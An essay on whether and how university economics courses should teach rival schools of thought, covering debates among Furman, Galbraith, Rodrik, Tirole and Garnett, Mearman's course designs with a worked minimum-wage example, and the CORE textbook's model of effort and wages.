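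Galbraith's other columns suggest which half of Furman's claim he rejects. In *Mainstream Economics*, he complains that "an antiquated school of thought" monopolises university resources, journals, promotions and research funds. Galbraith (2026) wrote in September that the chair of the Federal Reserve was beholden to mainstream ideas and could not rein in inflation by adjusting interest rates. In both complaints, he assumes that the mainstream holds views definite enough to be wrong.

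Furman and Galbraith disagree less than they seem to, because Furman is talking about what economists think and Galbraith largely about who holds the good positions. In *Exploring the Shape of Economics*, Baccini, Barabesi and Debernardi (2025) compared the field's journals in 2006, 2012 and 2019, linking them by shared editors, shared authors, common references and similar abstracts. Research topics changed after the financial crisis, but the links between journals stayed very stable, and shared editors had the most influence on the journal hierarchy. This suggests that a profession can have lasting gatekeepers even if its members don't share a single doctrine.

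Beginners do not meet the variety that Furman describes. The New Republic's *An Economist's Plan to Fight Fascism Through Lower Prices*, a review of Weber's book, quotes the reviewer's first-year textbook. In the textbook's example, a seller charges $20 after a disaster for water that cost $1 the week before. The textbook argues that at a lower price he would have sold out, and a thirsty baby would have had nothing. Many mainstream economists would add that a parent without $20 gets nothing either way, but a first-year student may see only the textbook's argument. Furman himself told Gillespie (2025), in *Obama Adviser Jason Furman on Biden, Neoliberalism, and Keynesian Economics*, that he would love economics to be "more ideologically balanced".

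Furman is right that "orthodox" and "heterodox" are poor headings for a syllabus, since the heterodox schools share no single theory. A lecturer can instead teach individual schools, such as the post-Keynesians, who have a framework that students can learn.

### The four humours

Some economists think that the claims of several excluded schools failed and that only historians need to know them, as with the medical theory of the four humours. For about two thousand years, European physicians explained illness as an imbalance of blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile, but no medical school now teaches this theory as a rival to modern physiology. Noah Smith makes a related comparison in *Heterodox vs. mainstream macroeconomics*, on his blog Noahpinion. He writes that biologists and physicists argue viciously about open questions, yet nobody hears of a "heterodox biology" shut out of the universities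 and waiting to triumph.

Economists have good evidence on some questions. SUERF's *Economics Ideology or Toolkit* (2024), a set of slides, quotes an economist on nearly a dozen studies comparing American states that extended unemployment benefits with states that did not. Ten more weeks of benefits added at most one week to the average time people spent out of work. The economist likens these studies to medical trials and calls the finding "unassailable". Bernstein gives two cases in which evidence changed economists' views. He was taught that minimum wages backfire and that trade makes everyone better off. Most economists now accept that moderate minimum wages eliminate few jobs and that import competition from China hurt many workers.

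But none of these findings eliminated a school. A post-Keynesian, a Marxian and a New Keynesian can all accept the figure of one week and still disagree about why unemployment exists. Minimum wage research overturned one model's prediction, and mainstream economists went on to use another model.

The schools disagree most about whole economies, where nobody can set up a control group. Between early 2022 and the summer of 2023, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from almost zero to above 5 per cent. American inflation fell from about 9 per cent to about 3, while unemployment stayed below 4 per cent for most of that time. A New Keynesian can say that higher rates restrained spending and kept people's expectations of inflation under control. A post-Keynesian can answer that weaker spending should have put more people out of work, and that inflation fell because energy and supply-chain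 shocks passed. Either can fit the same figures by adjusting a secondary assumption, such as how quickly interest rates take effect.

Evidence about individual firms does not always settle disputes between schools either. Textbooks usually assume that marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, rises with output. In *Political Economy Forever?*, Steve Keen, a fierce critic of neoclassical theory, cites studies from 1951 onwards that found constant or falling marginal costs, and he is indignant that the assumption survives. A defender might reply that costs still rise steeply once a factory is full, or that managers' survey answers do not measure what the theory means by cost. These replies are reasonable, but a Marxian faced with unwelcome evidence could make similar ones. Anyone who removes schools by the standard of the four humours would have to apply it to the textbook as well.

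Still, economists sometimes abandon a theory. Around 1980 the American and British authorities tried to control inflation by setting targets for money supply growth, as monetarists recommended. They gave up the targets because the relation between money and spending proved too unstable. Few course designers would now give monetarism three weeks. The comparison with medicine works better against a particular claim like this than against a whole school, which usually makes many claims and can survive the loss of one. A lecturer might decide that Marx's theory of prices has failed and still think his account of economic crises worth teaching.

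### Models instead of schools

Dani Rodrik, another Harvard economist, offers a way to avoid choosing between schools. In *Economics Rules* (2015), he describes economics as a collection of models, each fitting some circumstances and misleading in others. Veit (2019), in *Model Pluralism*, quotes his remark that models are "both economics' strength and its Achilles' heel". Rodrik thinks economists go wrong when they mistake one model for the only one. Loyalty to a school would be a similar mistake, because the economist has partly chosen the model before looking at the problem.

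In a competitive market, employers bid wages up until the last worker hired costs about as much as she adds to output. If a minimum wage law then raises her wage, she costs more than she adds, and the employer lets her go.

Now suppose that a town has a single employer, who must pay all workers the same wage. Ten people will work for £10 an hour, but an eleventh will come only for £11. With ten workers the wage bill is £100 an hour, and with eleven it is £121. The eleventh worker therefore costs the firm £21 an hour, and if she adds £15 to output it will not hire her. A legal minimum of £11 changes the sum. The firm must now pay £110 for ten workers anyway, so the eleventh costs only £11 more, and hiring her becomes profitable. (A minimum of £16 would rule her out again.)

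Economists therefore need to know how much power employers have in a particular labour market, which research can help to establish. A student trained this way learns to compare models and to ask when each applies. This is a valuable kind of pluralism, but it can be taught without mentioning Marx, Hayek or the post-Keynesians.

Decker (2025), in *The Strange Non-Death of Mainstream Economics*, gives the usual reply, which he takes from a 2006 article by Christian Arnsperger and Yanis Varoufakis. He argues that mainstream models, however varied, share three assumptions: events can be explained through individual agents, behaviour is the pursuit of preferences, and outcomes hover around an equilibrium. Both minimum-wage models make these assumptions. In each, workers and firms do the best they can for themselves, and employment settles where nobody wants to change anything. Rodrik's student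 can choose between the models without ever asking whether these assumptions are a good way to think about work.

Some economists defend the third assumption as a requirement. Keen's *Equilibrium (is) for Dummies* quotes Roger Farmer of the University of Warwick as saying that an economic model "requires an EQUILIBRIUM CONCEPT". By contrast, Arjun Jayadev and J.W. Mason belong to a heterodox Keynesian tradition that denies any natural tendency towards equilibrium. Economists in this tradition think crises are likely even when the system works as intended, according to *What Is Money?*, The Nation's review of their book. On the minimum wage, a post-Keynesian would ask what happens to total spending when low-paid workers have more money, while a Marxian would ask why so many people have nothing to sell but their labour.

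Decker has to interpret his three assumptions loosely to cover the whole mainstream. He includes agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals, although these individuals often follow rules of thumb rather than maximise anything, and the simulated economy may never reach equilibrium. Some rival schools also share some of these assumptions. Austrians explain everything through individuals and their purposes, so adding them to a course would do little to help students question individualism. They would be a better choice for questioning equilibrium, since they see markets as a never-ending process of discovery.

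This reply to Rodrik therefore justifies teaching a school only if that school rejects an assumption the rest of the course takes for granted. Marxian economics probably has the best claim. In *The Good The Bad and the Ugly*, an excerpt from a book of interviews, the Marxian economist Richard Wolff (2026) criticises Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis for trying to add power and class to neoclassical economics as its missing ingredient. Wolff thinks Marx defined the subject differently from the start. If he is right, students will not learn what Marx had in mind from neoclassical models, however many they study.

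### Tirole's letter and the charge of relativism

Rodrik at least tests whether a model fits the case before admitting it. The central question in a French dispute was whether heterodox economists accept any common test. French academics need approval from a national council for university posts and promotions, and the council has a separate section for each discipline. The Association française d'économie politique, a group of heterodox economists, asked for a new section for economists who work closely with the other social sciences. By the end of 2014 the government seemed ready to agree.

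Jean Tirole, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote to Geneviève Fioraso, the minister for higher education, to oppose the plan. His letter became public in early 2015. He argued that researchers must submit to the judgement of their peers by international standards, and that a separate section would let some economists escape this. He warned that it would promote a relativism of knowledge, "the antechamber of obscurantism". The government dropped the plan.

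The heterodox economists replied that they wanted peer review too, but by people who understood their work. They thought the existing section judged them largely by the rank of mainstream journals, which affected hiring in the way campaigners complain about elsewhere. Tirole's objection has some force, because any group of academics could ask for its own section and then approve its own members. But a single section whose members mostly belong to one tradition may not be a neutral judge either.

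The French dispute concerned research careers, where the case for pluralism is weaker than in teaching. Although Spash is a heterodox ecological economist himself, in *Pluralism in Economics* he considers pluralism essential to good teaching but thinks it leads to "incoherence and eclecticism" in science. A lecturer can explain a theory fairly while believing it to be false, but it is harder for a researcher to justify working with two contradictory theories at once.

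Even so, a lecturer needs some standard for choosing what to teach. According to Mother Jones, Rethinking Economics wants an economics that treats "competing economic theories and methods as legitimate", and a sceptic may reasonably ask which theories would not count as legitimate. Some investors, for example, time their trades by the planets, and nobody proposes spending a week of class on their method.

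In *The Economists of Tomorrow*, Alan Freeman answers the charge of relativism on behalf of the Association for Heterodox Economics. "Pluralism is not relativism," he writes, and the ultimate test of a theory is evidence. His pluralist student has to learn what each theory presupposes, check this against the facts, and judge between the theories. Freeman adds that critics cannot complain both that pluralism is too difficult for students and that it will lower standards. But both complaints could be true of a course in which students read widely in six traditions and never have to say that any of them is wrong. Freeman's students would have to make that judgement, so the criticism would not apply to his course.

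Freeman's answer has a more serious difficulty. If evidence rarely eliminates an economic theory, as pluralists say when someone mentions the four humours, then evidence alone will exclude very little, so a pluralist can't make both arguments at full strength. The best solution is probably to set a lower standard for teaching a school than for judging it correct. A school could earn a place if its members state their assumptions, say what would count against their claims, and use data to criticise one another's work. Several schools would meet that standard, and no one would have to decide which is right.

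This standard is close to Frederic Lee's description of heterodox theory, cited in *Heterodox Economics as a Positive Project* (2019), as an "empirically grounded" explanation of how societies provide for themselves under capitalism. The standard would still exclude some people whom pluralists usually include. Ludwig von Mises, a founder of modern Austrian economics, held that the basic laws of human action follow from reasoning alone and that no experience could refute them. Austrians who make testable claims about credit and recessions would have a better case for inclusion than his strict followers.

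### What psychology and politics students learn

In their 2014 open letter, the students assumed that other subjects already teach rival schools, and compared economics with psychology and politics. Psychology is a poor example. The British Psychological Society, which accredits British psychology degrees, expects students to cover biological, cognitive, developmental and social psychology, individual differences, research methods, and the subject's conceptual and historical issues. Most of these are topics rather than rival schools. Developmental and social psychologists study different things, but they use many of the same statistical methods and can usually accept each other's results. If this counts as pluralism, an economics degree with options in labour, health and development is already pluralist.

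Politics degrees also divide largely into topics, such as political thought, comparative government and international relations. But introductory courses in international relations commonly present realism, liberalism, Marxism and other theories as competing accounts of why states fight or cooperate. This is very close to what the campaigners want from economics courses.

Freeman supports the comparison by quoting the British benchmark statements current when he wrote, soon after the crisis. The politics statement listed competing approaches to international political theory, including realism, feminism and Marxism. The geography statement praised a "plurality of ways of knowing", and the theology statement said that much of the subject's excitement comes from its contested nature. The economics statement named no identifiable body of theory.

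His quotations show that the neighbouring subjects were more comfortable with disagreement, but not that every student had to study it. The politics statement says that lecturers "could" teach international theory through contending approaches or as normative theory, so it permits the first method without requiring it. Rival theories are also easier to teach in international relations, where a student can get a fair idea of realism from a week's reading, than in economics, where a student has to learn some algebra to use a post-Keynesian model.

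### Three ways to draw up a shortlist

Suppose a department already teaches New Keynesian economics and is deciding which of Austrian, Marxian, behavioural and post-Keynesian economics to add. It could choose by the number of active researchers in each school, by the school's empirical record, or by whether the school disagrees with the standard view on a currently debated policy question. These rules all sound fair, but they produce different lists.

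The department might count researchers and admit a school if most large economics departments employ someone who works in it. Behavioural economics passes easily, and the other three almost certainly fail. Decker estimates that heterodox approaches make up far less than 10 per cent of economics curricula in Europe and the United States, though he acknowledges that no comprehensive international study exists. But many Marxian scholars work in sociology, geography and politics, so a count across the social sciences would probably admit their school. In either case, the rule largely repeats past hiring decisions, which are part of what the campaigners object to.

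To judge a school's empirical record, the department might ask whether at least one of its distinctive claims has held up when outsiders examined it. Behavioural economists can point to the finding that many more workers save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out, which is hard to explain if people simply weigh up costs and benefits. Their wider record is less impressive than it once looked. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic papers, but by only 1.4 points in trials by American government "nudge units". Post-Keynesians can cite the Bank of England, which in 2014 published an account of bank lending much like theirs.

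The other two schools, Marxian and Austrian, do worse. Marxian economists still disagree about whether the rate of profit tends to fall, as Marx expected. In 2009 Robert Murphy, an Austrian, bet another economist that year-on-year consumer price inflation in America would reach 10 per cent before 2013. He lost but remained an Austrian. One lost bet does not refute a school, but Austrians would struggle to name a successful forecast that outsiders accept as theirs.

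If the department chooses schools for their disagreement, it must first pick a question on which they disagree. If the question is how to reduce inflation, post-Keynesians propose moderating wage and price claims and Austrians propose stopping monetary expansion, both of which differ from the New Keynesian remedy. Marxian economists also see a conflict over income behind inflation, so they would add little to the post-Keynesian account. Behavioural economists can help explain how people form expectations, but they have no rival remedy.

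| School | Active researchers | Empirical record | Disagreement over inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian | No | No | Yes |
| Marxian | No, unless other social sciences count | Doubtful | Overlaps with post-Keynesian |
| Behavioural | Yes | Yes | No |
| Post-Keynesian | No | Yes, on bank lending | Yes |

No school passes all three tests. A department that chose schools by their number of researchers would teach only behavioural economics, which the open letter did not list among the excluded traditions. If it chose by empirical record, it would teach behavioural and post-Keynesian economics, and if it chose by disagreement about inflation, it would teach post-Keynesian and Austrian economics.

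A different policy question would change the last list again. Fair Observer's *Should Economics be Mandatory for Undergraduates?* (2026) answers Samuel Abrams, who argues that rent controls lower the return on housing and so reduce future building. The reply starts from what Marxians call social reproduction, meaning whatever keeps workers able to turn up for work. Cheaper housing lowers the cost of living, which reduces the pressure on employers to raise wages and gives them a reason to favour rent control. Students are unlikely to work this out from a supply-and-demand diagram. An Austrian would mostly agree with Abrams and add little. If the question were how to get people to save for retirement, behavioural economics would be the obvious choice.

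Disagreement is probably the most useful of the three rules for teaching, because students can see what depends on the choice of theory. But it gives a lot of power to whoever picks the questions, and it needs a minimum standard of evidence to keep out the planetary investors. All four schools would be useful in a course on inflation, rents and retirement saving. But if each appeared only where it disagreed with the others, students might never spend long enough with any of them to learn how its economists think.

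## How rival schools are taught side by side

The design of a course largely determines whether students learn to use a school of thought or only to recognise it. Mearman (2007), in *Teaching heterodox economics concepts*, gave British lecturers three designs. They could add rival ideas to a standard course, teach a whole course from outside the mainstream, or teach every topic from more than one perspective in parallel. Mearman (2017), in *Teaching Heterodox Economics and Pluralism*, keeps all three but recommends a more argumentative version of the third.

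### Additions to a standard course

In the simplest design, the lecturer keeps the textbook and its usual topics and adds a criticism or rival idea to each topic. When the class reaches demand curves, for example, students also discuss Thorstein Veblen, the American institutionalist who argued that people buy some goods because they are expensive.

In *Pluralism in the economics curriculum*, a companion booklet of examples, Mearman (2017) describes a seminar on isoquants, the curves that show which combinations of two inputs produce the same output. Textbooks assume that these curves bow towards the origin, so that the more a producer relies on one input, the more of it he needs to replace a unit of the other. Students read an article on whether this assumption holds for cattle feed, and spend half the seminar discussing what it would mean for the theory if the assumption were wrong.

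A second-year banking module at Greenwich follows a standard textbook, but students also debate whether the authorities control the quantity of money or banks create it by lending. They compare mainstream explanations of financial crises with that of Hyman Minsky, who thought that long calm periods encourage the borrowing that leads to crises. They read one of Minsky's own papers as well as other people's summaries.

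In a typical exam question, students solve a problem in consumer theory and then criticise three of the assumptions behind it. To make room for the new material, the lecturer spends less time on things like long-run cost curves and repeated elasticity calculations.

A department can introduce this design without anyone's permission, but students can easily ignore it. They meet each rival school briefly, as an objection to the textbook, and never use it to explain anything. If most of the marks are for solving the problem, a student short of time will sensibly revise that part. Mearman also thinks occasional glimpses of other perspectives can confuse students more than a steady comparison would.

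### A course in one school

A lecturer who spends the whole term on one heterodox school has time to teach it properly. She usually begins with the school's history and its ideas about method, then covers the topics its economists care about, which may differ from those in the textbook. At the University of Macedonia in Greece, first-year students learn some economic history and the history of economic ideas before Marx's theory of value. They then continue to the "transformation problem", a long dispute over how the labour that goes into goods relates to their prices.

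Mearman suggests an exercise in which students form rival firms and make paper aeroplanes. The firms add workers in each round, count their output, and decide whether each person should make whole aeroplanes or just one fold. If the results show diminishing returns, any lecturer could use them to discuss the concept. A Marxian lecturer can also ask whether output rose because the students found a better method or because someone was making them work faster.

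Essays suit this kind of course because they require students to apply the school's concepts to a case instead of defining them. If the course covers several heterodox schools, Mearman would ask students to contrast Marxian, post-Keynesian and Austrian views on whether competition is good.

These courses are usually optional, and Mearman calls them "ghettos" when the rest of the degree ignores them. They probably attract students who are already sympathetic. A heterodox lecturer can also be as one-sided as any neoclassical colleague, and may cover mainstream economics only to criticize it. Even a student who also takes standard courses has to compare the schools on her own.

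### Several schools on every topic

Mearman thinks the third design teaches students most. In its weaker form, students hear two accounts of each topic, one after the other, and may never see them compared directly. He therefore recommends a five-step form he calls contending perspectives. The lecturer explains the mainstream treatment of a topic, criticises it from a rival school, sets out the rival's own account, and gives any mainstream reply. If the lecturer skipped that reply, the rival school would have the last word every week. Finally, students argue for a position of their own.

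This takes a lot of preparation, since the lecturer has to know both literatures well enough to find the replies. The course will probably also cover fewer topics.

When Mearman taught introductory microeconomics this way at an American college, he handed out a sheet with ten mainstream principles on one side and ten heterodox ones on the other. The mainstream side described economics as the study of choice under scarcity, and the heterodox side described it as the study of how societies provide for people's needs. To teach demand, he contrasted advertising that informs consumers with advertising that persuades them. Students watched half an hour of commercial television, listed the advertisements, worked out who the advertisers thought was watching, and analysed one advertisement in detail.

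Students also wrote three position papers, on consumers, firms and markets, in which they had to treat both sides fairly and reach a conclusion. Many took a position between the two. They accepted that advertising sways people and that preferences have social causes, but argued that individuals still choose, roughly according to what they expect will make them better off.

This design easily produces caricatures, as the sheet shows. Its mainstream side includes the claim that the natural world is not a necessary element in production, which hardly any economist believes. Mearman concedes that few orthodox economists would defend free markets as strongly as the sheet does, and says he made the contrasts stark so that students could work towards the middle. This seems reasonable for markets and government, where opinions form a range. It works less well for advertising, because mainstream economists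 have written about persuasion too, and Mearman cites some of them. The heterodox side also combines different schools. An Austrian would object to several of its principles, including the one that explains incomes by the relative power of races, genders and classes. A lecturer can avoid much of this distortion by comparing named schools or, better still, named economists.

Students may also learn the labels and little else. Moosavian (2022), in *Classicals versus Keynesians*, recommends a table contrasting two families of macroeconomists on 50 points. Prices are "fully flexible" for the classicals and "sticky" for the Keynesians, and a given hypothesis "holds" in one column and "does not hold" in the other. Moosavian argues that novices need such a structure before they can think critically, and the table would help with revision. But a student could memorise all 50 rows without being able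 to say how sticky prices affect employment. Mearman's own suggested exam questions include a short one with the same weakness, in which students classify listed economists as orthodox or heterodox.

The lecturer's own opinions are harder to keep out of the teaching. Mearman cites John Harvey, who wrote a textbook covering seven schools and found signs that his students had picked up his biases. A lecturer can reduce the problem by assigning texts by each school's supporters and by giving high marks to good defences of positions she rejects. She also has to convince students that she will mark this way, or they will write what they think she wants to read.

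### One class on a minimum wage

In Dallaire-Fortier's *Teaching Heterodox Economics* (2023), a collection of teachers' accounts, Mearman describes a first-year lecture he has given many times. Students vote on whether minimum wages increase unemployment. Mearman then shows them a supply and demand diagram in which a wage floor puts people out of work, followed by a Keynesian model in which higher pay goes to people who spend most of what they earn. He also tells them a story in which a Ford manager taunts a union official that the factory's robots will never join the union, and the official asks how the robots will buy Ford cars.

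A lecturer who adds numbers can show exactly where the theories disagree. Let w be the hourly wage in pounds and L the number of workers. Suppose that labour demand, which reflects what each extra worker adds to the value of output, is

w = 20 − 0.1L

and that labour supply, the wage needed to attract L workers, is

w = 4 + 0.1L

In a competitive market, labour supply equals labour demand at 80 workers and a wage of £12. If the government sets a minimum wage of £14, employers hire until 14 = 20 − 0.1L, which gives 60 workers, but 100 people want a job. That leaves 40 people without work, because there are 20 fewer jobs and 20 more people looking for one at the higher wage.

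Next, suppose the same curves face a single employer, as in the town where a minimum of £11 made an eleventh worker worth hiring. Hiring L workers costs L(4 + 0.1L), so one more worker adds 4 + 0.2L to the wage bill. The firm stops hiring where this equals what the worker adds to output:

4 + 0.2L = 20 − 0.1L

This gives about 53 workers at a wage of about £9.33. With the minimum at £14, an extra worker costs just £14, so the firm also hires until 14 = 20 − 0.1L. Employment therefore rises from about 53 to 60. A minimum of £12 would raise employment to 80, while anything above about £14.67 would reduce it below 53.

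Both markets end up with 60 workers earning £14 an hour, but one has lost 20 jobs and the other has gained nearly seven. Both models are mainstream, so students can usefully disagree without bringing in a second school.

A post-Keynesian would object that both models assume the labour demand curve stays fixed. Firms hire the workers they need to produce what they can sell, and workers are also customers. Suppose the new minimum applies to the competitive market and firms at first keep all 80 workers. The hourly wage bill rises from £960 to £1,120, and the extra £160 comes out of profits. If workers spend 90p of each additional pound, and owners cut their spending by 50p for each pound they lose, total spending rises by £64 an hour. Some of this comes back to the firms as orders. If those orders raise labour demand to w = 22 − 0.1L, firms will want 80 workers at £14, and nobody has to lose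 a job. If labour demand rises by half as much, they will want 70 workers.

These spending figures are invented, and a good class would challenge them. If firms dismissed 20 people immediately, the wage bill would fall to £840 and workers as a group would have less to spend. Firms might also raise prices to protect their profit margins, as post-Keynesians expect in their own account of inflation, and the workers' £14 would then buy less than it did before. The argument is more plausible if minimum-wage workers are a small part of the workforce, because prices will then rise by much less than their pay.

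Mearman's students voted again after seeing the two models, and a third time after he showed them British unemployment figures and a well-known American study of fast-food restaurants. Neither suggested that minimum wages had reduced employment. In 2023, the number of students who thought that minimum wages increase unemployment fell from 36 out of 100 to 26 out of 95, and then to 14 out of 92. The number answering "maybe" rose from 33 to 50. Mearman acknowledges that students may have guessed that he wanted them to say "maybe". "Maybe" is a good answer only if students can say what the effect depends on, such as how many employers compete for the same workers or where the extra wages go. Unlike a vote, a written question would show whether they can.

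### What the comparison is meant to teach

The oldest argument for this kind of teaching is that people do not understand a theory until they know its rivals. John Stuart Mill, who wrote the standard economics textbook of Victorian Britain, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859), "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He argued that a person who can't answer the opposing reasons has no grounds for preferring his own opinion. Mill exempted mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side, but not natural science, where scientists always have to show why another explanation of the same facts is wrong.

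The minimum wage class supports Mill's argument. A student who knows only the competitive model may think that a wage floor must destroy jobs. Once she has studied the model with a single employer, she knows that this result also requires employers to compete for workers. But both models are mainstream, so Mill's argument shows that students need rival views without showing that those views must come from different schools. Mill also wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will defend them as well as they can. One lecturer presenting every side can't fully provide that, which is another reason to assign original texts or invite a colleague from the other school.

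Many pluralist teachers rely on a scheme published in 1970 by William Perry, an American psychologist who interviewed Harvard undergraduates over their years at college. In a simplified version of the scheme, students start out believing that every question has a right answer and that the teacher knows it. When they find that experts disagree, they often decide that one opinion is as good as another. Later they recognise that some opinions have better support than others, and eventually they commit themselves to a position while accepting that they may have to revise it. Garnett, in *Rethinking The Pluralist Agenda In Economics Education*, explains that students move through these stages when they realise that a subject contains real uncertainty. Teaching rival schools is an obvious way to show them that uncertainty.

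Perry's scheme describes how students develop, but it does not show that a course on rival theories makes them develop faster. He also interviewed mostly men at one elite university. A lecturer who teaches only uncertainty may leave students stuck at the stage where everybody is entitled to an opinion, and a class that moves from "yes" to "maybe" could be heading there. Position papers suit Perry's last stage better because students have to commit to a view.

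Garnett quotes Peter Earl, an economist who began a pluralist course assuming that students expected a university to be a place of open debate. They expected neatly packaged knowledge, and the course ran into trouble. Later groups in New Zealand responded better, which Earl attributed largely to teaching them Perry's scheme at the start. Mearman advises starting with short essays that carry few marks. There is a separate dispute about how early in a degree to introduce pluralist teaching.

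Pluralists also hope that comparing theories will reveal hidden assumptions. It can do so only where the theories differ. The single-employer account of the minimum wage reveals the assumption that firms compete for workers, and the post-Keynesian account reveals the assumption that a higher minimum wage doesn't shift the labour demand curve. But all three accounts count only paid jobs, and the class may not notice that they leave out unpaid work such as childcare until a feminist economist points it out.

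Students can also find assumptions without studying a second school. In one of Mearman's experiments, a volunteer eats chocolate chip biscuits and rates the satisfaction from each, to test the textbook principle that each additional biscuit gives less pleasure than the last. The ratings generally fell only about half the time, and they rarely fell smoothly. American students asked why the volunteer couldn't have milk, and other students noticed that some biscuits had more chocolate in them. These students had discovered for themselves how heavily economists rely on the assumption of "other things being equal".

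The last aim is to prepare citizens for arguments about policy. Peterson and McGoldrick, in *Pluralism and Economic Education*, cite Charles Barone's view that students who know several perspectives, and the values behind them, can assess policy choices better. This is plausible for the minimum wage. Union leaders argue that low-paid workers spend what they earn, and employers warn of job losses, so a student who has met only one of these arguments is poorly prepared. But people in public debate seldom say which school their arguments come from, and much of the dispute is about how large the effects are, so a voter who knows three theories still has to judge whether £14 is too high for her town.

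Mearman also draws on Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of expert predictions, which collected about 28,000 forecasts of things like exchange rates and government deficits. Experts who stuck to one approach, whether free-market or Marxist, did worst and those who considered several frameworks did best, but very simple algorithms beat them all by almost any measure. The results suggest that flexible thinking is valuable, but because Tetlock studied how experts already thought, they can't show that a term spent studying rival schools would produce it.

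### Garnett's objection

Robert Garnett supports pluralist teaching but thinks many of his allies have confused the means with the end. His motto for reform is "one goal, many recipes", and the goal is for students to reason independently, which means reaching a justified conclusion on a question that no formula can settle and remaining willing to revise it. He agrees that exposure to several schools probably helps, but he thinks treating it as the only route to a pluralist education is as misguided as treating mathematics as the only route to economic knowledge.

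Garnett distinguishes independent judgement from the thinking that the standard course's textbook problems require, which may be very difficult but still leads to a single right answer. Calculating that the single employer will hire about 53 people is a problem of that kind. Deciding whether a real town resembles the single-employer model, and what to do if the evidence is mixed, requires judgement.

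In a 2011 working paper, Garnett and John Reardon describe other approaches. A lecturer can start from an economic problem and let students choose the concepts that help with it. A department can add a course on method or on the history of economic thought. Students can also do practical work in their community and bring what they see back to class. Peterson and McGoldrick suggest that lecturers plan backwards, deciding first what students should be able to do at the end, then how they will show it, and only then what to read. A lecturer who plans this way may find that two schools serve her purpose better than six.

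Garnett's approach also has a practical advantage. A neoclassical and a Marxian lecturer can agree that students should think for themselves without agreeing about Marx, and the department can start without waiting for a vacancy. But a reluctant department can easily claim that it already does this. Garnett himself cites the observation that economists tend to assume their analytical courses already teach critical thinking. An outsider can check roughly whether a degree includes post-Keynesian economics, but will find it much harder to check whether it encourages independent thought.

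Students also need to know the rival theories. A student who is good at comparing the competitive market with the single employer is still unlikely to think of the spending argument unless she has heard or read about it. Garnett's view is therefore more convincing for a single course than for a whole degree, which should teach students the main rival explanations as well as how to judge them. An examiner could test both by choosing a policy the class has never discussed, such as a tax on empty homes, and asking students which theory they would use, what a supporter of another theory would say, and what evidence would change their minds.

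## The alternative of one combined framework

The economists Samuel Bowles and Wendy Carlin think beginners can learn from Marx, Hayek and Keynes without comparing their schools. They helped write *The Economy*, a free introductory textbook from the CORE (Curriculum Open-access Resources in Economics) project. The book combines ideas from several schools into one framework, which students learn to use from the start.

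*Teaching of economics*, a 2017 press article, traces CORE to student protests in Chile in 2011, before the British discussions that followed the crisis. The Institute for New Economic Thinking helped fund CORE. La Vie des idées (2018), a French online review, describes a team of 23 writers and a long list of contributors, including well-known economists such as Esther Duflo and Barry Eichengreen. Oxford University Press published a printed edition in 2017.

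Many universities now use the book. *Should We Change How We Teach Heterodox Economics?* (Carment, 2026) cites Bowles and Carlin's 2020 figure of 310 universities in 63 countries. The International Economic Association's web page *CORE* reports over 165,000 students in more than 500 universities. The newer total covers all of CORE's books and teaching materials, and neither figure shows how much of the material each lecturer uses.

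CORE's team also asks students on the first day of their first economics class which problem economists should address most urgently. Between 2016 and 2024, 14,784 students in 29 countries answered. Inequality was consistently the most common answer, and others included climate change, inflation and poverty. The writers try to start from problems like these and bring in theory as students need it.

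### From burst tyres to a wage formula

The sixth unit of the second edition, by Margaret Stevens, Bowles and Carlin, is about firms and their employees. Its first section, CORE Econ's *Exploding tyres*, opens with Firestone's recall of 6.5 million tyres in 2000, after repeated blowouts on Ford Explorers. The American road safety agency linked the blowouts to 271 deaths. The economists Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas investigated the cause. Codes on the tyres showed that most of the faulty ones came from one of the firm's six plants, in Decatur, Illinois.

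In 1994 Firestone put the Decatur workers on 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, and cut new recruits' pay by 30 per cent. The union called a strike, and the firm hired 2,300 replacements. Experienced union members made most of the faulty tyres, either after the firm announced its demands or after the strike failed. Hardly any dated from the strike itself, although some union members later blamed the inexperienced replacements for the blowouts. The evidence suggested to Krueger and Mas that the workers had retaliated against the firm.

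A firm can evidently buy people's time without getting careful work. To explain why, the writers introduce Herbert Simon, a political scientist by training who won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon asked why firms hire employees instead of paying for each task separately. An employer who does not know in advance what will need doing cannot list it in a contract, so he pays for the worker's time and gives her instructions as he goes.

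In CORE Econ's *Getting employees to work hard*, a later section of the unit, the writers turn the problem into a game between an employer and a worker called Maria. The employer moves first and offers a wage w. Maria then either works as hard as he requires, which costs her c in effort, or makes no effort at all. If she shirks, she can expect to keep the job for s weeks before he finds out and fires her. She will then have to look for another job, which is worth wᵣ a week to her, her reservation wage. She plans h weeks ahead, and she will work if this pays at least as well as shirking:

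h(w − c) ≥ sw + (h − s)wᵣ

Rearranging this gives the lowest wage at which Maria will work. The employer offers exactly that, provided it is less than the value of what she produces:

w = wᵣ + c + [s / (h − s)]c

The first two terms compensate Maria for her effort and leave her no better off than if she were looking for work. The third is a rent, an extra payment she would lose if he fired her.

The unit's exercises use a cost of effort of $2 and a horizon of 156 weeks, or three years. Suppose wages and effort are counted by the hour and Maria's reservation wage is $10. At $12 an hour she has nothing to lose by being fired, so she shirks. To stop her from shirking, her employer has to pay about $12.29 if he needs 20 weeks to catch her, and $14 if he needs 78 weeks. Maria then works because she is afraid of losing the job. According to the unit, this means her employer has power over her,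 even though both agreed to the contract.

CORE Econ's *Unit 6 The firm and its employees* then moves from one worker to a whole firm. In its example, the wage that prevents shirking starts at €610 and reaches €660 with twenty employees, because a growing firm has to attract people with better alternatives. The firm is then in much the same position as the single employer in the minimum wage class, and CORE Econ draws the same conclusion about minimum wages.

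In *How to fix university economics courses*, Bowles (2018) traces the model's ideas to earlier economists. He writes that the conflict over effort comes "straight from Karl Marx". The contract cannot settle that conflict because information is scarce and local, which was Hayek's main theme. Ronald Coase, a Chicago economist, contributed the idea that firms replace prices with orders, and Simon described the employment relationship mathematically. Together these ideas also explain why there is normally some unemployment. Every employer pays a little more than people would accept, so more people want jobs than firms are willing to hire.

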